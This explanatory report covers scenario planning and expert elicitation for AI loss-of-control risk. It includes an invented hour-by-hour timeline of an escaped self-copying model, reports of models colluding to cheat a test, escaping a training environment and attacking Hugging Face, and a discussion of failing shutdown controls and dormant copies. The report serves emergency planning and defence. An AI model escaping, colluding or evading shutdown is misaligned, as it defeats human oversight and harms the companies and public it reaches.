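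The writers also have to decide when to stop dividing steps into smaller ones. Murray and colleagues use a procedure similar to a fault tree and keep splitting a step until an expert could estimate each part, but they warn against splitting too far. An expert may be able to judge whether a state's hackers would get into a network without listing every route, and naming particular routes leaves out all the others. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent event.

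System-theoretic process analysis starts from the controls that are supposed to keep a system safe. The analyst maps who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it were never given, were wrong, or came at the wrong time.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an imaginary AI company, modelled on public documents, whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The company's safety team can order a running copy of the agent to stop, and one failure the paper examines is a stop order that arrives after the agent has done harm. The team may have seen the need in time but had to wait for the company's approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. In both cases every part worked as designed. An analyst could include slow approval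 in a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, whereas process analysis requires the analyst to ask of every command whether it could arrive too late.

The causes can be organisational as well as technical. In an example from *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), security staff wrongly believe they can safely let an AI agent finish its task if they watch it more closely. They also lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when the heads of research resist. A scenario containing only "the company shuts the model down" would leave out that argument, which might take up most of the time available.

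Carlucci and colleagues compared companies' published safety frameworks and found no named person or team with the authority to pause or restrict the use of a model inside the company, and no named owner for incident reporting. They did find a named authority that could expand a model's use before an audit. Companies may well have assigned the other two duties privately, but a government official who writes a scenario from public documents cannot identify whom to call.

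Event trees and fault trees work best when an incident has a clear beginning, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Carlucci and colleagues use a related method, functional resonance analysis, to describe how a company could lose control through months of sensible decisions. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and review a growing amount of AI-written code with the same number of people. Each change is small, but all of them weaken the controls. This kind of scenario is hard to plan for because there is no obvious moment to activate the plan. The writers have to choose a trigger, such as a limit on the number of open exceptions.

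None of these methods produces a single correct answer. According to Carlucci and colleagues, different analysts working from the same documents would probably find different hazards. Many of the candidate hazards in their study came from a language model, which could also have skewed the list.

### Worked example: an escaped copy

The timeline below expands the self-copying scenario. The hours are invented so that each decision must be made under pressure. The timeline begins with the copy already running because a planner does not need to know how it got out.

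| Time | Event | Who could notice | Who must decide, and what | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A copy of an unreleased model starts running on rented cloud computers | The developer's monitoring staff, or the cloud company's fraud team | Nobody yet | Alarms that reach a person on duty |
| Hour 6 | A log review at the developer turns up activity that nobody can explain | A security analyst | The head of security: whether to halt the original model while staff investigate | Authority to halt it without the research team's consent |
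| Hour 14 | Another company reports an intrusion to the police, without knowing its source | The victim | The police: which agency should take the case | A single contact point for suspected AI incidents |
| Hour 20 | The developer confirms that a copy exists outside its systems | The developer's engineers | The chief executive: whether to tell the government and cloud companies at once | A duty to report, and phone numbers that work at night |
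| Hour 26 | A cloud company finds the account, on machines in another country | The cloud company | Its security and legal staff: whether to suspend the account | Contract terms or a legal order, and a way to preserve evidence |
| Hour 40 | A second copy turns up at a different cloud company | The second company | The lead government agency: whether to ask all providers to search | Emergency powers and contacts abroad |
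| Day 5 | Searches find no more copies | Nobody can be certain | The lead agency: when to declare the incident over | An agreed test for ending the response |

Two events from 2026 suggest that the early rows are optimistic. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that models in a cybersecurity test were colluding to cheat. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* describes a later case in which a model got out of a training environment that had no internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI discovered this only afterwards and paused training of its most advanced models. Planners should therefore also run a version of the scenario in which the developer learns of the copy after three weeks.

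The row for hour 14 also has a precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. The first official to hear of the incident was probably a police officer with no reason to suspect an AI company, whereas many plans would assume that the developer reports it first.

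An engineer from an AI company would correct mistakes about the technology. For example, an official might write that the developer "switches the model off" at hour 6, but halting the original would not stop a copy on someone else's computers. The engineer could say how long it takes to confirm that a copy exists, which records would show it, and how dangerous this model is. The engineer could also list what the copy needs to keep running, such as computing power, a network connection and a way to pay the bill. Responders might be able to stop the copy by cutting off any one of these.

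A cloud operator would know how the incident looks to the company renting out the machines. The company may see only a paying customer whose machines are busy, like most customers' machines. If the customer rented them through a reseller, the name on the account is little help in identifying the customer. The operator would also point out the risks of acting fast. Deleting the machines may destroy evidence that could lead to the second copy, and suspending the wrong account could shut down an innocent customer's service, perhaps a hospital's. The scenario should specify who pays for such a mistake, because that affects how quickly the company acts.

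An emergency official would ask who is in charge at each hour, what the law allows, what to tell the public and what evidence justifies stronger measures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the possible measures into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down parts of the network and denying the AI system computing power, with several countries acting together. The most severe includes cutting off electricity and other critical infrastructure, which would do the public great harm. In the timeline, the move from the first class to the second comes at about hour 40, and the official would insist on settling beforehand who can authorise it.

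Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, from accidental ones, in which control fails because of how systems interact. For accidents, the framework recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. For adversarial incidents, it recommends deliberate steps that responders keep in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone, since an AI system could leave dormant copies behind. The distinction is useful, but in this scenario nobody could make it before hour 20. The framework doesn't cover detection and verification, so the scenario's writers have to work out for themselves the hours in which responders must act without knowing which kind of incident they face.

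The three experts would probably disagree at hour 6. The engineer may want to keep the original model running to study what it did, while the official wants it off. The cloud operator has not yet been told about the problem, and would object to that more than to either choice. A good scenario keeps this conflict in the text so that the people who actually hold these jobs can settle it during a rehearsal.

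### Vivid stories, familiar plots and missing factors

A detailed timeline is dangerous because readers tend to find a story more believable as details are added, even though each detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. If each of the six later rows in the table had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence, once the copy had started to run, would be only about 26%.

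GO-Science and CFG both chose not to attach probabilities to their scenarios. That avoids false precision, but it leaves readers to judge likelihood from the quality of the writing. Memorable names and year-by-year plots, which CFG used, can make a scenario seem more likely. Organisers can reduce this effect by asking for a probability estimate for the event alone before anyone reads the story. They can also mark which details a plan should depend on. In the worked example, the plan should depend on the machines being abroad but not on which country they are in.

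Writers also reuse familiar plots. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) searched 130 works for descriptions of AI escaping human control. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for the researchers to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in damage to critical infrastructure such as power grids. The works usually set their scenarios in the United States. A planner in another country who borrowed one would have to replace the American agencies and legal powers, which are the most important part of the scenario.

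The method explains some of this pattern. Stix and colleagues point out that the harm from extinction is easier to quantify than the harm from a confused and partial disaster, so extinction passed their test for detail more easily. They also left out the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome was too uncertain. Even so, 12 usable scenarios from 130 works is a small number, and a panel that has read the same works is likely to reproduce them. Outside criticism can help. CFG's writers had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but their reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, and CFG kept both endings.

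CFG's 20 reviewers came from universities, civil society and government. CFG deliberately excluded people with direct ties to industry, although one reviewer had previously worked at OpenAI. The British government chose to include such people. Nobody has built the same set of scenarios with and without industry's help, so it is hard to say which scenarios either group missed.

A systematic search of a grid built from a fixed list of factors feels complete even when the list leaves something out. GO-Science says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on the use of AI, but trust is not one of its six factors. It also generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more widely, though it notes that laws or public resistance could prevent this.

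The omission in CFG's list matters more for the worked example. One of the 16 factors it dropped was whether AI companies' security can prevent the theft of their models. CFG dropped it because it mostly acts through other factors, such as whether powerful models become public. That makes sense in a study of global politics, but a planner preparing for an escaped model would put the security of the developer's systems near the top of the list.

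Organisers can look for missing factors by considering outcomes outside the grid. The 2023 British report added "wildcards", which are more radical outcomes for each factor. In the 2026 update, GO-Science asks officials to test their plans against a policy that fails, a trend that stops and an event that nobody expected. As an example of a policy failure, it suggests that safety checks agreed between governments and AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything it could do.

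Scenario builders can also check whether real incidents fit their lists. SaferAI's lists could cover the target and method of the attack on Hugging Face. However, its list of attackers runs from hobbyists to states and does not include an AI model that nobody had told to attack Hugging Face.

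## How experts estimate the probability and harm of a scenario

Analysts break a scenario into parts, ask experts to estimate each one, and multiply the answers. For a scenario in which AI models escape, the parts are how often a model will try to escape, how likely it is to get past each obstacle, and how much damage an escape would do. Experts can estimate these more easily than the total damage from escaped models in an average year, which few could estimate directly.

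### Breaking a scenario into parts

The expected loss per year from a scenario is the number of times its trigger occurs in a year, times the probability of each later step given the earlier ones, times the harm per incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models try to copy themselves out of a developer's systems twice a year. Each attempt has a 50% chance of getting past the developer's security. A copy that gets out has a 20% chance of obtaining computing power elsewhere, and one that does has a 10% chance of running for three days before anyone stops it. That gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 incidents a year, or one every 50 years on average. If an incident costs $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

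The multiplication only works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the experts who answered 0.2 and 0.1 were picturing an ordinary copy. A copy that has beaten the developer's security has shown some skill and may have stolen passwords. If the organisers point this out, the same experts might answer 0.6 and 0.5. The result is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 incidents a year, and the expected loss is $15 million. Both figures are fifteen times higher, only because the experts now assume that the earlier steps succeeded. An earlier step can also make later ones less likely to succeed, for example by setting off an alarm that alerts the defenders.

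SaferAI, whose grid of cyberattacks appeared in the previous section, asks experts to estimate each step of an attack on the assumption that the previous step has succeeded. Its method, which Murray and colleagues describe, also splits the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could attract new attackers and speed up existing ones. However, the model does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, even though more criminals would probably attempt an attack that had become more likely to succeed.

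Some steps can succeed by more than one route. If a copy could obtain computing power in two independent ways, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance is only that of the chosen route. Small errors also compound along a chain. An expert who overestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 10% will overstate the final probability by a factor of about 2.6.

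### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects its estimates with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend a panel of about 10 to 20 people.

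Each expert first researches and answers the questions without consulting the other experts, though they may consult anyone else. The organisers then circulate everyone's answers under codenames, and a facilitator leads a discussion, asking for instance what would have to happen for the true figure to be very high. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts do not have to agree. Afterwards they answer again in private, and the organisers combine the second set of answers.

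For a quantity, such as the number of hours before a developer notices an escaped copy, each expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it, whereas starting with the extremes makes them think about what could produce those values. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence also seems to reduce overconfidence, even though the organisers later convert all the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 4 to 40 hours, a best guess of 10 and a confidence of 60%. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 2 to 50 hours.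 The expert can correct the new range in the second round if it looks wrong.

Hemming and colleagues recommend dropping the fourth question when experts estimate the probability of a single event, because few people can say how confident they are in a range of probabilities. SaferAI keeps the question when it asks about probabilities. Keeping it is easier to defend for cybercrime, where a probability can mean the share of many attempts that succeed, than for an AI disaster that may happen once or never.

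SaferAI also departs from the guide by giving experts background figures before their first answers. The guide would withhold these figures until the discussion, because experts may anchor on them. But an expert who has no idea how often ordinary attacks succeed will struggle to estimate how much AI would help attackers.

In the guide's example of a successful discussion, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave best guesses of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the panel's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol has also helped groups predict which scientific findings other researchers could reproduce.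 However, much of this evidence comes from the protocol's developers, and it concerns questions whose answers someone could look up or soon find out.

### From ranges to a yearly risk

SaferAI turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely the expert considers each possible value. It treats the best guess as the peak of the curve and fits the width to the expert's range and confidence. Multiplying the best guesses together would lose the experts' uncertainty. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which only allows values between zero and one. For quantities such as financial damage, it uses the related PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one.

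The mean can be far from the best guess. If the most likely damage is $4 million and the limits of the curve are $1 million and $31 million, the mean is $8 million, because the curve extends much further above the best guess than below it. The choice of curve also affects the result. Hemming and colleagues caution that their basic protocol was not designed to produce distributions, that it does not specify whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a peak, and that nobody has yet tested a standard way of fitting the curves.

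A computer then combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. The results of thousands of runs form a distribution for the overall risk. A planner can use it to find, for example, the loss that 5% of the runs exceeded.

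Drawing all the values in a run from one expert keeps that person's views together. Suppose a scenario has two steps, and one expert gives each a probability of 0.1 while another gives each 0.9. If the organisers average the answers for each step first, they get 0.5 for each step and 0.25 for the scenario. If they calculate each expert's result first, they get 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. The first method combines the optimist's view of one step with the pessimist's view of the other, although neither expert holds that combination of views.

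SaferAI's experts give a range for the average harm, so the simulation's output shows how unsure they are about that average but not how bad the worst incident could be. If most incidents cost little and a few cost billions, three figures around the average can easily understate the total. Murray and colleagues accept this and advise separately modelling extreme losses, which emergency planners most need to know about.

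### Combining the panel's answers

An organiser who needs one probability can combine the experts' answers using a pooling rule. Alternatively, the organiser can have the experts talk until they agree on a figure, which *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls behavioural aggregation.

The table compares three pooling rules using estimates from a panel of three experts. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability into odds (10% is 1 to 9, or 0.111), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability.

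| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 40% | 17.3% | 10% | 10.3% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 2%, 10%, 80% | 30.7% | 10% | 17.3% |

The arithmetic mean is the usual choice because it is simple and often beats individual experts. It makes most sense when any of the three experts could be right and the organiser cannot tell which. A one-in-three chance that the true probability is 40% should worry a planner, and the arithmetic mean reflects that chance. SaferAI's simulation follows the same logic by giving each expert an equal share of the runs. However, one very high answer can raise the mean a lot.

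The median limits the effect of extreme answers, which is useful when they come from a misreading but a drawback when the outlier is right. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between 0.01% and 1%, which is large for rare events, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which an equivalent method, averaging the logarithms of the odds, outperformed other standard rules. However, one very low answer can sharply reduce the geometric mean. In the second row, a single dismissive expert cuts it from 10.3% to 1.9%, and an answer of zero would reduce it to zero.

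Some analysts then move the average further from 50%, because averages of well-calibrated forecasts tend to be too cautious. They have to choose how far to move it, and Hanea and colleagues tuned this setting on questions with known outcomes. Their setting for one set of questions, about whether psychology findings would replicate, would change the 17.3% in the table to about 0.3%. Nobody has the outcomes needed to choose a setting for AI catastrophes, so planners should avoid this step. Organisers can also give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions, as the next section discusses.

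When the team compared many rules on three sets of real forecasts, most did better than the simple average and the median, but most performed similarly to one another. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the usual calculations assume independent judgements, and that the combined distribution does not represent any real person's view. Experts who have just discussed a question for an hour are no longer fully independent. For contingency planning, a reasonable default is to report the arithmetic mean beside every expert's own answer, so that readers can see whether the mean reflects a shared view or falls between two camps.

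### Experts' estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime

Experts split into two such camps in an early trial of the method. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers later excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

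The workshop covered one step of an attack on a large company. In this step, a criminal group develops malicious software and gets it running on the company's systems. The organisers told the experts that a group without AI would succeed 25% of the time, a figure professional forecasters had supplied for another study. They then described five security puzzles from Cybench, a set of tests for AI models. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The experts had seven and a half minutes to give a first answer, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

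The combined results suggested that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range was becoming relevant by late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete more than half of the tasks in Cybench.

The wide range came mainly from disagreement between the two groups the organisers had divided the experts into. For the hardest puzzle, the three remaining members of one group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two remaining members of the other both answered 38%. The average of the five answers is 58%, about 12 points from the nearest answer.

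Experts who gave higher estimates thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable AI model would help them greatly. Those who gave lower estimates thought that few criminals know how to use AI well, and that results on self-contained puzzles are weak evidence about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. A trial comparing people who attempt realistic tasks with and without AI might settle this disagreement, but more puzzle tests would not.

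The discussions may have widened the split. On the easiest puzzle, before any discussion, six of the seven people in the published table gave answers between 25% and 35%, and the two groups' answers overlapped. The seventh answered 75% and dropped to 30% after the discussion. By the second puzzle, the groups' first answers no longer overlapped. One member of the lower group wrote on the last puzzle that the discussion had changed which question to focus on. With so few people, the split could also be chance. But a planner who had convened only one of these groups would have seen its members nearly agree, on either 38% or a little over 70%, with no sign that another qualified group would disagree.

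Some of the variation arose because the question did not specify how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, or whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Experts asked about these details and made different assumptions. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their answers with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

SaferAI fixed several of these problems in a larger study published in December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated the parts of one scenario, in which a moderately capable criminal group extorts money from a small business, and gave full ranges as well as best guesses. They made two rounds of estimates in their own time. Between rounds, they joined an online discussion led by superforecasters,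 who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

The scenario has ten parts, and estimating each at five levels of AI capability would have required 50 sets of estimates per expert per round. SaferAI reduced the number by leaving out any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Even so, one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. For the other eight scenarios in the study, SaferAI used language models to simulate the experts.

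The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. In the simulated results for the whole scenario, a small number of very large losses pulled the mean yearly loss above the loss in at least three quarters of the runs. A planner who quoted only the mean would therefore overstate the loss in a typical run.

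The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently stayed confident even when they were far from the group's average. They were not necessarily wrong, since the rest of the group could be mistaken.

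Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the stated baseline for attackers without it. The researchers suspect that the expert overlooked the baseline, though someone who thought the baseline was far too high might have given the same answer. Another expert gave identical estimates for one part of the scenario at every level of AI capability. This expert may have been careless, or may have concluded that the tests were irrelevant to that part. A short follow-up call could settle both cases, and an organiser should make it before using the figures in a simulation.

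### Can a reviewer catch a bad estimate?

SaferAI also has a specialist review each baseline, the estimate of risk without AI. To test this review, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model and rewrote the explanations to match. They raised one best guess from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and cut a third from 90% to 25%. The reviewer judged the first two too high and the third too low. The researchers conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

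One reviewer and three false figures are too little evidence for that conclusion. The researchers had also warned the reviewer that the model might contain deliberate errors, a warning nobody gets in ordinary work. Two of the three objections were mild. The reviewer called one figure "probably a little high", suggesting 60% instead of 85%, and said the other felt "a little high, too".

The published log also covers only the three altered figures, so it does not show how many of the nine unaltered figures the reviewer would have changed. Someone who objected to six of the twelve figures at random would catch all three altered ones about one time in 11. A better test would use several reviewers, give some of them no warning and count the false alarms. Even that test would show only that specialists agree with SaferAI's original estimates, and both could be wrong.

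### False precision

Critics often object that this kind of work makes guesses look like measurements. The figure "17.3%" has three digits, although the answers behind it ranged from 2% to 40%. Officials who copy the figure into a briefing tend to leave out the range and the assumptions. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions for now.

High confidence is also hard to justify when a conclusion depends on many judgements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, which the researchers think would be very difficult for claims about the future. They still recommend trying to put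 numbers on confidence, because the attempt exposes weaknesses in the argument.

The Cybench workshop supports that advice. The two groups gave figures of 38% and 70% and had to explain their reasoning, which showed that they disagreed about what the tests mean for real attacks. If the organisers had instead asked whether AI would help criminals "significantly", both groups might have said yes. That wording would have avoided false precision but also hidden the disagreement.

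Supporters of numerical estimates also argue that people can check them. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and the yearly totals do not change, the modelers have to look for the mistake. This works best for common events. In the invented example at the start of this section, three years without an incident would have a probability of about 94% under the lower estimate and 41% under the higher, so three such years would not show which estimate was right. Cybercrime statistics are hard to interpret for a different reason. AI and the attacks are changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in attacks is due to AI.

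The individual steps of a scenario are easier to check than the whole. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before controlled trials of how much AI helps attackers, then compare the predictions with the results. A developer could test one part of the self-copying scenario by staging a model's escape and measuring how long its security team takes to notice.

Suppose a safeguard in the invented example costs $3 million a year and would halve the risk. It would save $500,000 a year if the expected loss is $1 million, and $7.5 million if the expected loss is $15 million. To choose between those two cases, planners need to find out whether success at one step makes success at the next more likely, which they can't learn by adding more decimal places to the estimates.

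## How experts' calibration is scored and used to weight them

The two groups of specialists in the Cybench workshop disagreed sharply about how much AI would help criminals. Averaging their answers treats both groups as equally reliable. Organisers can test that assumption with the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the late 1980s. The experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The organisers then give the experts who did best more weight on the questions that nobody can check.

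### The calibration score

For each seed question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. For example, a security specialist might answer 4, 20 and 90 when asked how many hours a company took to notice a certain break-in.

The three values mark out four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would see 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and call the shares that actually occurred s. The model measures the gap between them as

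I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p),

with one term for each interval and zero for an empty one. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some gap, because 10 or 20 questions are a small sample. The model therefore calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the expert's. If the expert is calibrated and the N seed questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how far counts stray from their expected values by chance. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds the expert's value of 2N × I(s, p). A score near zero means that a calibrated expert would be very unlikely to show a gap that large.

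The table applies this to two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions, and adds the best result that ten questions allow.

| | True answers in the four intervals | I(s, p) | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.002 |
| Best possible | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

All ten true answers fell between Expert A's 5% and 95% values. Those ranges may be a little too wide, but a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges would contain all ten answers about 35% of the time, so Expert A's score stays high. Six of the ten answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, when only about one should have. Expert B's ranges are too narrow, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

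Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that a score of 1 requires at least 20 seed questions, because ten answers cannot fall into the intervals in the expected proportions. They also warn against reading much into the difference between two high scores. In their example, two experts give identical ranges for ten questions, but one gets four of the middle values exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the model counts an exact match as falling in the interval below the middle value. They would treat any score above roughly 0.05 as good.

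### Information, cut-off and weight

A well-calibrated expert can still tell a planner very little by giving wide ranges for everything. The model therefore adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the organisers find the smallest span that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. The information score for the question is Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of that span that each of the expert's four intervals takes up. The expert's overall information score is the average across the seed questions.

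Suppose the span for the break-in question runs from 0 to 100 hours. Expert A answers 10, 30 and 80, so the intervals take up 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 of the span, and the information score is 0.21. Expert B answers 20, 30 and 40, which gives a score of 1.16.

An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, α. If the information scores in the example are typical of all ten seeds, and the cut-off is low enough to keep both experts, Expert A's weight is 0.55 × 0.21, or about 0.12, and Expert B's is about 0.002. After the organisers scale the weights to add up to one, Expert A has 98% of the total, although Expert B gave far more precise answers.

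Calibration usually affects an expert's weight much more than information does. Cooke writes in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* that the best calibration score in a panel is generally at least 10,000 times the worst, whereas halving the width of a range only about doubles its information score. Information therefore matters mostly when experts have similar calibration.

To set the cut-off, the organisers try different values, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the value whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information. They then use the resulting weights to average the experts' full probability curves for the questions of interest. An expert with a respectable score can get no weight if a smaller group without them performs best on the seed questions.

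Cooke shows that, with the cut-off, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. In one variant, the weights change from question to question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar topic gets less weight on that question.

### Evidence that the weights help

Experts' calibration varies widely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compiled results from 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions in total. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

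To test whether the differences were due to luck, the researchers randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the experts within each panel were equally good, the panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in only about a fifth of panels.

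It is harder to show that weights based on these differences improve the answers a planner needs, because the true answers rarely become known. Researchers instead hold back some of the seeds, calculate the weights from the rest and test them on the ones held back. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 panels held between 2006 and 2015, on subjects including volcanoes, airport safety and invasive carp. They set the weights with 80% of the seeds and averaged the results over every possible split. The performance-weighted combination beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels, and its combined score (calibration times information) was typically 1.44 times as high. When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same seeds used to set them, the ratio was 3.36, so part of the larger advantage came from overfitting,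 which means fitting the weights to chance features of one set of questions.

In the larger collection, which includes the same 33 panels, performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of 49 cases, and the typical ratio was 1.63. The gain came from narrower ranges. On the hidden seeds, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. An emergency planner might disagree, because a range that is slightly too narrow is more likely to leave out the extreme case that the plan is meant to cover.

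The study also found that, as a single best estimate, a simple average of the experts' middle values was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted combination. But combining the experts' full curves with equal weights removed most of that excess error, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. The average of their middle values was 533, while both ways of combining the full curves came close to 200. An organiser who has no time for seed questions can therefore still gain a lot by asking experts for ranges and combining the full curves with equal weights.

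### Overfitting and too few seeds

Cooke developed the model and co-wrote both of these studies. Other researchers' early tests gave less consistent results. In 2008, Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 panels and then, a year later, no significant difference across 40.

These critics hid one seed question at a time, and Colson and Cooke argue that this biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts earn the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester hides one tail, the remaining tosses give the first expert four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the hidden tail only a 32% chance. Hiding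 a head makes the forecast for heads too low by the same amount. The bias is real, but the example also shows that a single question can change the weights sharply.

A panel of 20 experts on melting ice sheets, scored on 16 seeds, shows the same instability in practice. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the weighting method in general but do not validate any particular panel's weights.

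Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which experts expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Cooke proved that the full weighting scheme rewards honesty in the long run, but ten questions are too few for that result to apply. The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

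Extra seeds help less when the same event can affect many of their answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined a panel on political violence whose 21 seeds included the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. A worldwide surge in terrorism would have put several true answers above everyone's 95% value at once, and the formula, which assumes independent questions, would have counted that one surprise as several mistakes. Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, although the estimate depends on how the questions are assumed to be related.

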